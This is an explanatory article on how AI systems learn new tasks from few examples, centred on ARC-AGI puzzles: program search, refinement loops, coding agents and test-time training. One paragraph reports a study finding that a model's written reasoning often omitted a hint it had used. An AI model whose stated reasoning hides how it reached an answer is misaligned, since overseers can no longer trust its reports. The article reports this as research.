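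Lake and Baroni tested a harder kind of novelty in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023). They asked 25 people to learn an artificial language from 14 examples. Some words stood for coloured circles ("dax" might mean a red circle), and others stood for operations, such as repeating the previous circle three times or swapping the order of two parts. When the participants then followed instructions that combined these words in new ways, they got the answer exactly right about 81% of the time.

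The researchers trained a small transformer on many such languages, changing the meanings of the words each time. Memorising that "dax" means red would not help, so the network had to work out each word from the examples it was given. It answered about 82% of the questions correctly on the test that people had taken. Its results were close to people's partly because the researchers had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training data.

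The network had no special mechanism for symbols, yet it could apply an operation like "swap" to words it had just seen for the first time, which directly contradicts the claim that networks can't do this. But it failed when a test needed longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those in training. People, by contrast, can usually repeat something five times after learning to repeat it three times. As with regression, training on many related tasks produced a general method whose limits depended on the range of those tasks.

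### Reasoning before answering

The networks described so far answer straight away, but a reasoning model can first write down guesses and test them. On the toy puzzle, it might try rotation, find that Example 2 rules it out, and switch to mirroring. Later steps can build on what the model has already written, whereas a network that answers directly gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token of its answer.

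Developers teach models to reason mostly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early case. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded a model for correct answers and for using the right format, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck and revise earlier steps.

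When a reasoning model tests possible rules against the examples, the process resembles program search, but the model can also use ideas that are hard to express in a domain-specific language, such as "the shape that looks most like a container". However, a program search can test every program up to a given length, which shows whether any of them fits. A reasoning model tries whatever its training makes likely, so it may never reach the right idea or may retry one it has already rejected. It can also misapply a rule to an example, and so reject a correct rule or keep a wrong one.

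A model's written reasoning is not necessarily the procedure that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to prompts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The rule a model writes down may therefore differ from the one it follows, whereas anyone can run a program that fits the examples and see what it does.

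### Learning from manuals and rulebooks

People also learn new tasks from explanations, and in 2023 researchers tested whether language models could do the same with a grammar book. In the test, called Machine Translation from One Book, a model translates between English and Kalamang, a language so rare that it hardly appears in training data. *Back to School* (2024) compares this task to how a linguist or language learner might start on an unfamiliar language. The first models tested could fit only parts of the book in their contexts. Later models could fit the whole book, and their translations improved.

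*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that the improvement came almost entirely from the book's example sentences with translations, and hardly at all from its explanations of grammar. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A conventional translation model trained further on the sentences did about as well as a language model with the book. So this was few-shot learning from examples, and the models of 2024 made little use of rules that someone had already worked out.

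*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) is a broader test. It uses 500 documents, written by experts, containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or fresh experimental data. Each document comes with several tasks, 1,899 in all. GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without the documents and 23.7% with them. That was the best result of the ten models tested, which averaged 17.2% with the documents. All ten are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores describe the models of late 2025.

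In one task, the document was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent flight using a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to send or where. The response met only two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

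The scoring makes the results look worse than they might, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. By their count, 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, failed on exactly one requirement, so their description of most failures as near misses is too generous. Forgiving a single miss would raise the score only to about 37%.

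Dou and colleagues also conclude that models are worse at discovering laws from data than at applying rules they are given. Models solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks in the empirical discovery and simulation category, about six percentage points less than in the other categories. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average. The low scores came from tasks based on observational data and simulated environments. The documents for these tasks are also the longest on average, and every model whose results the researchers broke down by length did worse as the input grew. It is therefore unclear how much of the difficulty comes from induction and how much from document length.

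More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 went from 21.2% with low reasoning effort to 23.7% with high, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several subcategories. Adding images does not make the problem easier either. *CLBench-V* (2026) tests whether models can find evidence in documents with pictures, charts and maps, apply new information from them, and learn new knowledge. The best of six models scored only 0.2847 overall.

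Zhong and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures on CL-bench. None of twelve existing methods, including better document search and asking the model to check its own work, raised GPT-5.1's score by even one percentage point. Many of the missed requirements were local rules that the user's question did not mention. For example, one rule required a log to include a fixed warning label if a number was missing from a sequence. About 77% of such rules could not be guessed from the question, though nearly all of them were in the document.

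The researchers then had the model list the document's rules before answering, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. The content of the list mattered, because giving the model a list from a different task made it do worse than with no list, and general criticism with the same amount of computing brought no gain. GPT-5.1 could find the rules when asked, since its lists covered 94% of those the graders checked, but even with a list and a checking step it failed more than 70% of the tasks.

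## How does a system write a program for a problem it has just met?

The simplest method is to try every program, starting with the shortest. The rule in the toy puzzle was "mirror, then recolour 1 as 2". Suppose a small language has 20 operations, including "mirror" and "recolour 1 as 2". A computer first runs the 20 one-step programs on the examples. None fits; "mirror" alone, for instance, leaves the 1 unchanged. It then runs the 400 two-step programs and finds two that fit, because the two operations give the same result in either order.

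Each further step multiplies the number of programs by 20:

```
Steps    Programs        Time at a million programs a second
  2      400             less than a millisecond
  5      3.2 million     3 seconds
 10      about 10^13     4 months
```

A larger language makes the search even longer. With 40 operations instead of 20, there are 1,024 times as many ten-step programs, and trying them all would take more than 300 years.

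Many programs do the same thing, so a search can save time by skipping duplicates. There are about a billion ways to write ten flips and rotations in a row, but the result is always one of the eight ways to flip or rotate a square onto itself. If two unfinished programs turn the example inputs into the same grids, the search needs to continue only one of them. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran 89,600 differently written programs from a realistic language for grid puzzles on a fixed set of grids. They rejected about 39% for behaving just like another program, in most cases after a flip or rotation of the grids.

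A search can also try the most likely programs first. Suppose a neural network, given the examples, assigns the right operation a probability of 0.5 at each step. If the computer samples operations from these probabilities, it produces the correct ten-step program about once in 1,024 samples (0.5^10). Blind guessing would produce it about once in 10^13. These odds depend heavily on how good the network's guesses are. With a probability of 0.9 per step, about one sample in three is correct, but with 0.2 only about one in ten million is. These figures assume that only one program is correct and that the network's guesses stay equally good after a mistake.

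### Spreadsheets and brute force

Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, avoids most of the search by working backwards from the output. To turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", the algorithm can split the output into "Smith", a comma and space, "J", and a full stop. Each piece is either fixed text or copied from the input. The algorithm could copy "Smith" as the last word, everything after the space, or characters six to ten.

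Four pieces with ten possible descriptions each combine into 10,000 programs, but the algorithm stores only the 40 descriptions, since any description of one piece can go with any description of the others. If the user then types "Lovelace, A." next to "Ada Lovelace", the algorithm discards the description "characters six to ten" because it would give "ovela" instead of "Lovelace". The system chooses among the remaining programs using a ranking based partly on simplicity.

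Working backwards is harder with grids because many operations lose information. A 2 in the toy puzzle's output may have been a 1 that the rule recoloured, or a 2 all along. The best entries in the first ARC contest, in 2020, therefore searched forwards. Their developers wrote a library of grid operations, and the programs tried chains of these operations until one reproduced the examples. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), some developers also wrote the search in low-level code to make it faster.

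The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while no deep learning entry solved more than 1%. ARC Prize later reported that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one 2020 team, and that all of these teams used some form of brute-force search. So for about half of that test, the difficulty was mostly choosing a good set of operations and searching quickly. When ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-2, it removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve this way.

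### Learning new operations

The 2020 teams wrote their operations by hand. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns new operations from the programs it has already found. It repeats a cycle with a "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases:

1. While awake, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to decide which operations to try first.
2. In the first sleep phase, it looks for fragments that occur in several solutions. It adds a fragment to the language as a new operation if this shortens the total description of the language and the solutions, which is the minimum description length principle again.
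3. In the second, it trains the neural network to predict which operations a task needs. It uses tasks it has solved and invented tasks, or "dreams", which it makes by running random programs from its current language.

Learned operations can speed up the search by making programs shorter. Suppose the language of 20 operations gains five new ones, each combining two old ones. A ten-step program made entirely of these pairs now takes five steps, so it is one of about 10 million possible programs (25^5) instead of one of about 10 trillion (20^10). But a ten-step program that uses none of the pairs becomes harder to find, because there are about nine times as many programs of that length. Learned operations therefore speed up the search only if later tasks resemble earlier ones.

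*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolutionary search for ARC, identifies an adaptation of DreamCoder as the first use of neural networks to guide program search on ARC-AGI-1. Eric Pang later replaced the small guiding network with a language model that writes Python. His system adds useful new programs to a library that the model can draw on for later puzzles. A public copy of the code, *arc agi*, includes a library of 538 programs that the system wrote while working through the training tasks. The system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $2.56 a task and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

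### Proposing, checking and repairing

A language model trained on a lot of code already puts high probability on sensible programs, and it can write them in a general language such as Python instead of a small language designed for grid puzzles. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks he tried.

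Repairing a program can be much cheaper than starting again. Suppose a ten-step program has eight correct steps, and its errors reveal which two are wrong. With a probability of 0.5 for each repair, the model needs about four tries, whereas a fresh attempt at the whole program would succeed once in 1,024. Systems that use this idea run a refinement loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

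```
pool = empty list
repeat until the budget runs out or enough programs fit:
    if the pool is empty:
        program = model writes one from the examples
    else:
        parent  = a promising program from the pool
        program = model revises parent, given its errors
    outputs = run program on every example input
    errors  = differences between outputs and correct outputs
    add program and errors to the pool
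run the programs without errors on the new input
submit the two most common answers
```

The last line gives two answers because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 allow two attempts at each test grid.

On the toy puzzle, the model might first write "rotate, then recolour 1 as 2". This program gets Example 1 right and four cells of Example 2 wrong. Another attempt, "mirror" alone, gets neither example right but has only two wrong cells in total. A loop that counts solved examples would choose the rotation program to revise, while one that counts wrong cells would choose the mirror program. The mirror program is the better choice here because it needs only one more operation. But counting wrong cells can also mislead, because a program that returns an empty grid gets only four cells wrong, as many as the rotation program. This is one reason to keep a varied pool and revise several programs rather than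 always the one with the best score.

Jeremy Berman built two well-known systems of this kind. The first, which he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and revise Python programs. It scored 53.6% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a result ARC Prize confirmed in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The rules allowed up to $10,000 in model fees for 500 tasks, or $20 per task.

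Berman's second system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, uses instructions in English instead of Python programs. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $8.42 a task, and 29.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the best language models on their own scored 16% at the time. English can express ideas that are awkward to code, but when an output is wrong, the system has no way to determine whether the rule is wrong or the model misapplied it. Berman also switched to a newer model, Grok 4, so comparing his two results does not isolate the effect of switching to English.

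SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, alternates between running a refinement loop and further training its model on the programs the loop produced, including those that failed. Failed programs are useful for training because each one correctly solves some other puzzle. If the rotation program is wrong for the toy puzzle, the system can run it on the same inputs and treat its outputs as correct, which creates a new training puzzle with a known solution. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test using open models, without a hand-made language for grids or a collection of human solutions.

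The approach did not carry over easily to ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes about three months of attempts to extend SOAR to it, which ended with a semi-private score of 1.67%, equivalent to two of the 120 tasks. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 usually combine two or more rules, which may explain part of the drop. If combining rules lengthens a program from five steps to ten, a model that gets each step right half the time goes from one correct program in 32 samples to one in 1,024, and the loop may never get a program close enough to repair.

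The startup Poetiq built a refinement loop around commercial models without retraining them. Its software has a model write code, runs and checks the code, asks the model for corrections, and combines the results of several runs. Chollet and colleagues report that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task. Weeks later, in December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq had also changed its prompts and code between the two results, and the tasks were different, so the new model may not account for the whole improvement.

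Poetiq's system also decides when to stop. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the system averages fewer than two model requests per problem. That is hard to reconcile with the $31 run, which cost 38 times as much as using Gemini 3 Pro alone. The average may come from easier puzzles or a cheaper configuration.

A refinement loop can improve a weak model considerably and still leave it far behind a strong one using the same search method. The AI company Imbue evolved programs in a similar way and reached 34% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to its report *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026). The company also says its method made cheap models two to three times as good.

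### Using a program as a second opinion

Li and colleagues' hybrid system first tried to solve each puzzle by writing a program, then predicted the answer directly if no program worked. Programs also generated the training puzzles for both methods. A language model wrote variations of a small set of puzzle-generating programs, and each variation produced many new puzzles.

Nguyen and Trinh's solver, built on the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B, works in the opposite order. It first reasons to an answer grid, then writes a Python program, runs it on the examples, and can submit the program's output as its second attempt. They found that programs that reproduced the examples were usually right on the test too. This is a better use of the second attempt than another unverified guess, which could easily repeat the first mistake.

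With this check, some further training and better scheduling, the solver's semi-private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the increase came from how the system ran the model, not from training. The contest allows twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, enough for about 62,000 tokens of reasoning per test grid. That covers one long attempt but not two, and when the limit forced the model to answer early, it was rarely right. The final score is close to the 42.36% that ARC Prize measured for the original model without a time limit. The program check may have helped the system solve some extra puzzles, but much of the improvement probably came from using the available time better.

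### Coding agents

In a basic refinement loop, software outside the model controls when a program runs and what feedback the model gets. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to a code interpreter and its own files, controls more of this itself. It can run any code before it settles on a rule. On the toy puzzle, it could print the position of each coloured cell before and after the change, find that the row stays the same, and test only rules that keep cells in their rows. This would rule out rotation before the agent had written a complete program.

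A reasoning model without a code interpreter can do something similar in its written reasoning, but often at great length. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that Chollet and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version set to think harder, used 138,000. Longer reasoning allows more checks, but this task didn't need them. Running code is also more reliable than working through a large grid in text, where a model can miscount rows or misread cells.

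By December 2026, Frieder's coding agents had scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, within the limits of four graphics processors and twelve hours. Despite its name, that leaderboard uses semi-private tasks. The agents write and test programs, but a later stage can revise the answers, so the system can submit a correct grid even if no agent found a correct program.

Frieder used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that was too large to run alongside many agents on this hardware. To make room, he removed some of its internal components, called experts, and stored the remaining experts with only three bits per weight. A small helper model, trained on the agents' earlier work, sped up writing by drafting likely tokens for the main model to accept or reject. These steps gave the agents more attempts in the same twelve hours.

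Nguyen and Trinh tested the same open model with a tool for checking programs, on the same kind of hardware, and got 56.67% on the semi-private tasks. That is about 30 points below Frieder's score, so a program checker alone isn't enough to match his result. He credits a combination of choices in how he designed, trained and ran the system, not any single component.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with a score of 91.25% on the private tasks. Faisal says that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline but does not describe how Chen's works, so the score can't be counted as evidence for coding agents, or for program synthesis over direct prediction.

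### Search without a neural network

AlexNot uses program search without a neural network. Case and Danger wrote pattern matchers for concepts from core knowledge, and these matchers suggest ways to build a program for the grids. An evolutionary search then varies the programs and favours those that compress the examples best.

This helps guide the search even before any program fits. In the bit counts used earlier for the toy puzzle, "mirror" alone takes 19 bits, 3 for the program and 16 to correct its two wrong cells. The correct program takes 14 and the rotation program 46. A search that prefers short descriptions would therefore keep "mirror" and discard the rotation program, although of the two, only the rotation program gets a whole example right.

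AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost about $0.000035. Poetiq's run with Gemini 3 Pro cost nearly 900,000 times as much per task and scored about four times as high, though on hidden tasks, which Poetiq could not have studied in advance. AlexNot is good evidence that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need neither a language model nor much computing. Case and Danger built prior knowledge into its pattern matchers, so the result does not show that a machine can do without such knowledge.

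They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They concluded that the combination is better than either part. But when Nguyen and Trinh ran the released version of NVARC repeatedly, it averaged 28.96%, and scores from identical configurations varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combined score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above that average, so a lucky run could account for the difference.

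Search can also solve tasks that a language model doesn't solve outright. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a language model solved two of 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks outright, and a genetic search, which mutates and recombines programs, solved four more. The total of six is a low score by the standards of 2026.

### What remains hard

Even a perfect search can return the wrong program if the examples fit more than one rule. Nguyen and Trinh's attempt to generate unambiguous puzzles automatically shows how hard this is to prevent. For each rule, their generator looked for six pairs of grids, five as examples and one as the test. It accepted them only if up to eight similar rules, and every rule that differed from the correct one in a single part, failed on at least two pairs. Twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying an example's output, also had to fail. The generator found suitable pairs for 71%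 of the rules it tried. Its checks covered only the closest alternatives in one small language, and a solver that writes Python could find many more wrong programs that fit the examples.

A solver can sometimes detect the ambiguity by taking several programs that fit the examples and running them on the new input. In the toy puzzle, the mirror rule and the rule about the highest coloured cell give different answers, so a system with two attempts could submit both. If there are more than two plausible answers, it has to judge which rule the puzzle's author probably meant. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* treats this choice as the main difficulty, because models are often confident in wrong answers and asking them how sure they are isn't enough to identify the right one.

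Refinement loops also depend on a check that a computer can carry out. In grid puzzles, a program can test whether an output matches the example, but many ordinary requests allow no such test. If someone asks for a fair summary of a dispute, no program can compare a draft with the correct answer. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a task if the model had enough relevant knowledge and the task provided feedback that a computer could verify. They added that building such checks is expensive, specialised work. A model can write its own checklist instead, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments on CL-bench, but the gain there was modest.

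A third difficulty is finding a concept that the available operations do not express. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) gives some idea of how much a fixed language can cover. People had written programs in one such language for 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The researchers then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro five solved tasks and asked it to write programs for 392 others. It wrote correct programs for 361. They sampled only five responses for each task, so the 31 failures may be due to missing operations or too few attempts.

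The new operations DreamCoder adds to its language are shorthand for combinations of old ones, so they make some programs easier to find but don't let the language express anything new. In Python, a programmer can define almost any operation on a grid, but a model still has to find the right one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* listed one ARC-AGI-2 task as unsolved in June 2026 in which a person might see small spaceships with particles inside them. The rule removes the particles and extends them in a line from each ship's nose. Code for finding the nose is not especially hard to write, but a solver must first recognize that the shapes have a front and a back.

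Recombining a fixed set of operations may also be a poor way to teach a model such concepts. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 training puzzles from 12,000 different rules in their language. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised NVARC's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but adding the generated puzzles, or training only on puzzles of this kind, brought no further improvement. The generated grids were about twice as large as real ones, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Either this mismatch or a lack of new concepts could explain why the generated puzzles didn't help.

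## How does a system retrain itself on a few examples?

The worked examples in a puzzle come with their answers, so a system can use them as practice problems. It hides one answer, has the model predict it from the other examples, and adjusts the weights to make the correct grid more probable. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, built a full procedure for language models around this idea. In simplified form:

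```
for each puzzle:
    practice = empty list
    for each example in the puzzle:
        hide its output and keep the other examples as the prompt
        add this item to practice
        add flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of it
    attach a small set of new weights to the model
    train only the new weights on practice
    for each flip or rotation:
        transform the puzzle, predict the answer, undo the transformation
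    submit the two most common answers
    remove the new weights
```

The toy puzzle has two examples, so there are two ways to hide one. Each can appear in eight orientations, which gives 16 practice items. The puzzle uses three colours besides 0, which can be replaced with three distinct colours in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways, bringing the total to 8,064. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle.

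Each transformed copy has a slightly different rule. If the system turns every grid a quarter-turn, "mirror left to right" becomes "mirror top to bottom", and a colour swap may turn "recolour 1 as 2" into "recolour 5 as 8". The model therefore trains on a family of related rules, and it also learns which family to prefer. Example 1 alone fits both mirroring and rotation, so when the system hides Example 2, the prompt is consistent with either. The hidden answer is a mirror image, and training on it makes the model favour mirroring.

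Retraining billions of weights for every puzzle would be slow, so Akyürek and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, they contain about 524,000 numbers in total, or 3% as many as W.

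After training, the model predicts the answer to several transformed versions of the puzzle. Here the system has turned the new input clockwise, along with the examples in the prompt:

```
New input     Turned        Prediction    Turned back

0 0 0         0 3 0         0 0 0         0 0 0
3 0 0   ->    1 0 0   ->    2 0 0   ->    0 0 3
0 1 0         0 0 0         0 3 0         0 2 0
```

The correct rule gives the same final grid however the system turned the puzzle, while mistakes tend to differ, so a vote favours the correct answer. Akyürek and colleagues voted in two rounds, first keeping the three most common answers under each transformation, then choosing the two most common overall.

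### What the extra training adds

Researchers tested the parts of the procedure on 80 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, using a one-billion-parameter model already trained on synthetic puzzles. With test-time training, the model solved about six times as many tasks. Compared with the full procedure, it solved 55% fewer without the transformed copies and 38% fewer when it practised on each input and output with no other examples in the prompt. The 38% drop suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to use the prompt better. Sharing one set of added weights among all the puzzles reduced the number solved by 24%.

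On all 400 public tasks, the score of a model with eight billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, though the higher score also includes the effect of voting. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8python, has the same problem. It reports 9.0% for a network of 50 million parameters with one plain prediction per puzzle, and 47.75% with test-time training and 128 transformed predictions. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that the examples matter. When the researchers trained on examples with wrong answers, the improvement on ARC-AGI-1 disappeared and accuracy was 2%.

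Test-time training also makes direct prediction more like program writing in which tasks it solves. Li and colleagues' direct predictor had solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program writer solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' procedure, it solved 73.5% of them. Combining the improved predictor with the program writer raised the public score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. Akyürek and colleagues thought those tasks might differ more from the training puzzles. The public score may also have been inflated, because they chose some settings using public tasks and the underlying model might have seen public tasks before.

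### Training on puzzles made in advance

The ARChitects, who had the top score in the 2024 contest, used the same kind of training but chose their answers differently. As Nguyen and Trinh describe it, the system builds many possible grids token by token and drops each one once its probability falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, at most ten complete grids can remain, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The system then calculates how probable each remaining grid is when the puzzle is flipped, rotated or recoloured. Suppose one grid has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in three versions, and another has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying them gives 0.1 and 0.016, so the system chooses the first grid even though the second has the highest single probability. The system scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

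NVARC, which Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA built for the 2025 contest, follows this design. Its main model, which has at most four billion parameters, was first trained on many synthetic puzzles, then on each test puzzle's examples. It scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but that score doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed.

Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, measured the effect of synthetic data separately, though in a different kind of network. They trained networks from scratch on ARC puzzles, including the public evaluation tasks' examples but not their test answers. They then repeated the training with extra synthetic examples that followed the rules of ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 training tasks. In their best design, the score on the public evaluation tasks doubled from 18.6% to 37.2%. A coding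 agent wrote programs to generate the extra examples, and the researchers checked the results with software, by eye and with a second AI model.

Nguyen and Trinh, by contrast, found that their generated puzzles did not improve NVARC. Zhao and colleagues' extra examples followed the rules of official puzzles, while Nguyen and Trinh's followed new rules assembled from a small language. NVARC had also already trained on many synthetic puzzles, so it had less to gain from more of them.

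### Networks with millions of parameters

Some researchers don't use a language model. Two models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) by Guan Wang and colleagues and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, start with random weights and train only on puzzles. HRM has two connected modules that update at different speeds, while TRM applies one small network repeatedly.

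TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. In each round, it updates the working numbers several times, using the input grid and the current draft, and then revises the draft. Chollet and colleagues report up to 16 rounds. On the toy puzzle, an early draft might have both cells in the right places but show a 1 instead of a 2, and a later round could correct the colour.

Each network predicts an answer from the input grid and a list of 512 numbers that stands for the puzzle, without reading the examples. Training adjusts both the list and the network until the network reproduces the puzzle's examples, so the list becomes a learned label for the rule. Every flipped, rotated or recoloured version of a puzzle has its own list. For ARC-AGI-1, that makes about 876,000 lists with 448 million numbers in total, compared with seven million in TRM's network.

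Zhao and colleagues' system, CHARM, needs far fewer numbers because it builds each list from parts that stand for the puzzle, its orientation and its colours, plus a short correction for each version. The table compares CHARM with HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), a later network in the same family. All scores are for public evaluation tasks, with two attempts, and the parameter counts are for ARC-AGI-1.

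| System | Parameters in the network | Parameters including the lists | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| URM | 14 million | 462 million | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

CHARM is the only one of the four that used synthetic examples, which account for much of its lead. Changing the network itself can bring smaller gains. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a simplified TRM.

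ARC Prize analysed HRM in August 2025 to find out which parts produced its score. According to Zhao and colleagues, the analysis pointed to the repeated revision of answers and the transformed copies of training puzzles, and identified the lists as important but poorly understood. HRM's two-speed design also seems to matter little, since TRM scored slightly higher without it.

Even the repeated revision may be unnecessary. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (March 2026) describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer that nearly matched TRM on the public evaluation set. Training it from scratch and running it on every puzzle took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics processor and cost 67 cents in total. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde's earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and cost $2.

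This transformer also uses a learned list for each puzzle, but all the transformed copies share it. Removing the lists reduced the score from 44% to 24%. The model's three-dimensional coordinates place each output cell directly above the matching input cell, and replacing them with a simple count of tokens also reduced the score to 24%. When mvakde trained a separate network on each puzzle, the score fell to 20%, so more than half of the original score depended on learning from other puzzles at the same time.

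CompressARC, which fits a 76,000-parameter network to a single puzzle, also scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1, and it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Zhao and colleagues' account shows that HRM and TRM train on all the puzzles together, although Chollet and colleagues describe them as training on just one task's examples, like CompressARC.

Joint training is harder in a contest, where the test puzzles stay hidden until the system runs. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that TRM's normal training takes about 750,000 steps, while the contest allows time for only about 15,000 steps with half as many items in each, or about a hundredth of the training. The paper's solution is to train TRM on public puzzles first, then on the hidden puzzles' examples.

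Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard in 2026. Because that leaderboard uses semi-private tasks, this result is better evidence than CHARM's higher score that a small network can handle puzzles its developers have not seen. Faisal does not name the network or explain how it works, so it is unclear how much of its score came from synthetic puzzles.

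### Practice or adaptation?

Training on thousands of similar puzzles may only make a system good at that kind of puzzle. mvakde argues that language models learn to solve ARC tasks, not to reason in general, and points out that models which did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared. But Chollet and colleagues describe the test as one where every puzzle follows a different logic, so a solver has to discover each rule for itself and cannot prepare for it in advance.

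A new rule can still be made of familiar parts. According to mvakde, every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Zhao and colleagues doubled the score on evaluation puzzles by adding examples that followed only the rules of training puzzles. Examples based on ARC-AGI-1 rules alone raised it to 28.5%. So developers can effectively prepare a system for the kind of puzzle it will be given, even though they can't prepare it for a particular one. In Chollet's formula, this preparation counts as prior knowledge or experience, so it lowers the intelligence implied by a given score.

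Prior training doesn't explain all of CHARM's success, though. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained CHARM on ARC-AGI-1, froze the network, and fitted only a new list of 512 numbers to each unseen puzzle's examples. It solved 39.7% of 233 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles and 10.8% of 114 public evaluation puzzles. The network had never trained on these puzzles, so it must have got their rules from the examples. But the low score on the harder evaluation puzzles suggests that it can adapt only to rules fairly close to those it learned in training.

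HRM, TRM and mvakde's transformer train on the worked examples in the test puzzles. Critics call this training on the test, but any solver is allowed to use those examples, and the answers stay hidden. mvakde accepts that learning from all the test puzzles at once is less realistic than meeting them one at a time. The transformer's 20% score with separate training is therefore a better estimate of what it can learn from a single puzzle.

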